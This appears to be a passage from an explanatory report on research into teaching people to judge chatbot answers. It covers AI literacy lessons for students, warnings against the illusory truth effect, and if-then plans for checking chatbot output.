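Two studies of lessons for school students had different results. In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) randomly assigned 36 Estonian students to read either a short introduction to ChatGPT or a longer text that also covered how it works, its limits and how to use it. The longer text took about four minutes to read. The students then worked on eight maths puzzles with suggestions from ChatGPT, half of which were wrong.

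Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues tested a two-hour workshop in a French school (*Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, 2026). Two days later, 116 pupils solved science problems with a chatbot, including 76 who had attended the workshop and 40 who had not. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, and half the prompts left out information the chatbot needed.

| | Good suggestions accepted (%) | Bad suggestions accepted (%) | Difference (points) |
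|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's answers, short introduction | 80.9 | 55.9 | 25.0 |
| ChatGPT's answers, four-minute lesson | 63.2 | 48.7 | 14.5 |
| Suggested prompts, no workshop | 79.2 | 66.7 | 12.5 |
| Suggested prompts, two-hour workshop | 74.4 | 51.5 | 22.9 |

The four-minute lesson seems to have made students more suspicious. It clearly increased underreliance (d = 0.78), but the drop in overreliance was small and could be due to chance (d = −0.25). Students who took longer to decide accepted fewer wrong suggestions but also rejected more right ones. The sample was small, and Puppart and Aru excluded five students for skimming the longer text, which may have left the groups slightly different. They also cite an earlier experiment by Morrill and Noetel in which a five-minute text reduced both kinds of mistake.

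The workshop did better. Pupils who attended were more likely to ask a follow-up question after using a bad prompt (59% compared with 28%, d = 0.80), and their judgements of whether the chatbot's answer was correct depended more on whether the prompt had been good. They averaged 11.4 out of 20, compared with 10.3 for the others. But their improvement at telling good prompts from bad ones could be due to chance (d = 0.27). The school assigned whole classes to the workshop according to their timetables, and 27 of the attendees missed the test, so the groups may have differed from the start.

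Questionnaires are a poor way to judge such lessons. The pupils' ratings of their attitudes to AI and their own thinking barely correlated with their scores. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) tested a role-playing exercise on how developers train language models. People who did it rated their AI literacy higher than a control group did (55.2 vs. 51.4), but trust in AI fell by about the same amount in both groups. According to Neuroscience News' *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse*, people who knew more about AI overestimated their performance with ChatGPT more than novices did. A log would show whether a lesson changed what people accept.

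### Warnings and plans

Warning people that a feeling can mislead them has little effect. In *The illusion of insight*, Grimmer, Tangen and colleagues (2023) gave 255 people the anagrams that trick people into false insights. A simple warning didn't reduce false insights, and a detailed explanation of the trick reduced them only slightly.

Warnings about repetition have had mixed results. *Unveiling the truth* (Nadarevic and Aßfalg, 2016) reports two experiments. In the first, telling people to consider whether they had already seen a statement didn't reliably reduce the illusory truth effect. In the second, the researchers added reminders and questions to make sure people had understood. The effect then shrank but didn't disappear, and people showed no sign of becoming too sceptical of familiar statements.

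In *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026) combined 182 studies and found no reliable benefit from warnings. But *Only Half of What I'll Tell You is True* reports three experiments in which the illusory truth effect was more than twice as large without a warning, and the benefit of the warning lasted at least three to six days. These experiments are better evidence that a warning can work if it comes before people read the claims, because they compared warnings directly, while the review compared studies that differed in many other ways.

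Judging each claim on first reading may work better than a general warning. In the review by Ye and colleagues, the illusory truth effect was 0.10 standard deviations when people had first judged whether each statement was true, and 0.42 when they had first done an unrelated task. The benefit seems to fade after about two days. Rating confidence in a log makes people judge each answer as they read it, so the rating itself may help a little, though nobody has tested this with chatbots.

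Another approach is an *if-then plan*, which ties an action to a cue, such as "If I'm about to send someone a date from a chatbot, then I'll open the source first." Such plans have helped people follow through on other intentions, like exercising, but none of these training studies tested one. The cue should be something visible, like a date, a dose or a citation. A plan that begins "If I feel unsure" would miss the eight errors the housing adviser felt certain about. A team could test its plan by randomly assigning half its members to use it, then comparing overreliance and underreliance in the two groups' logs.
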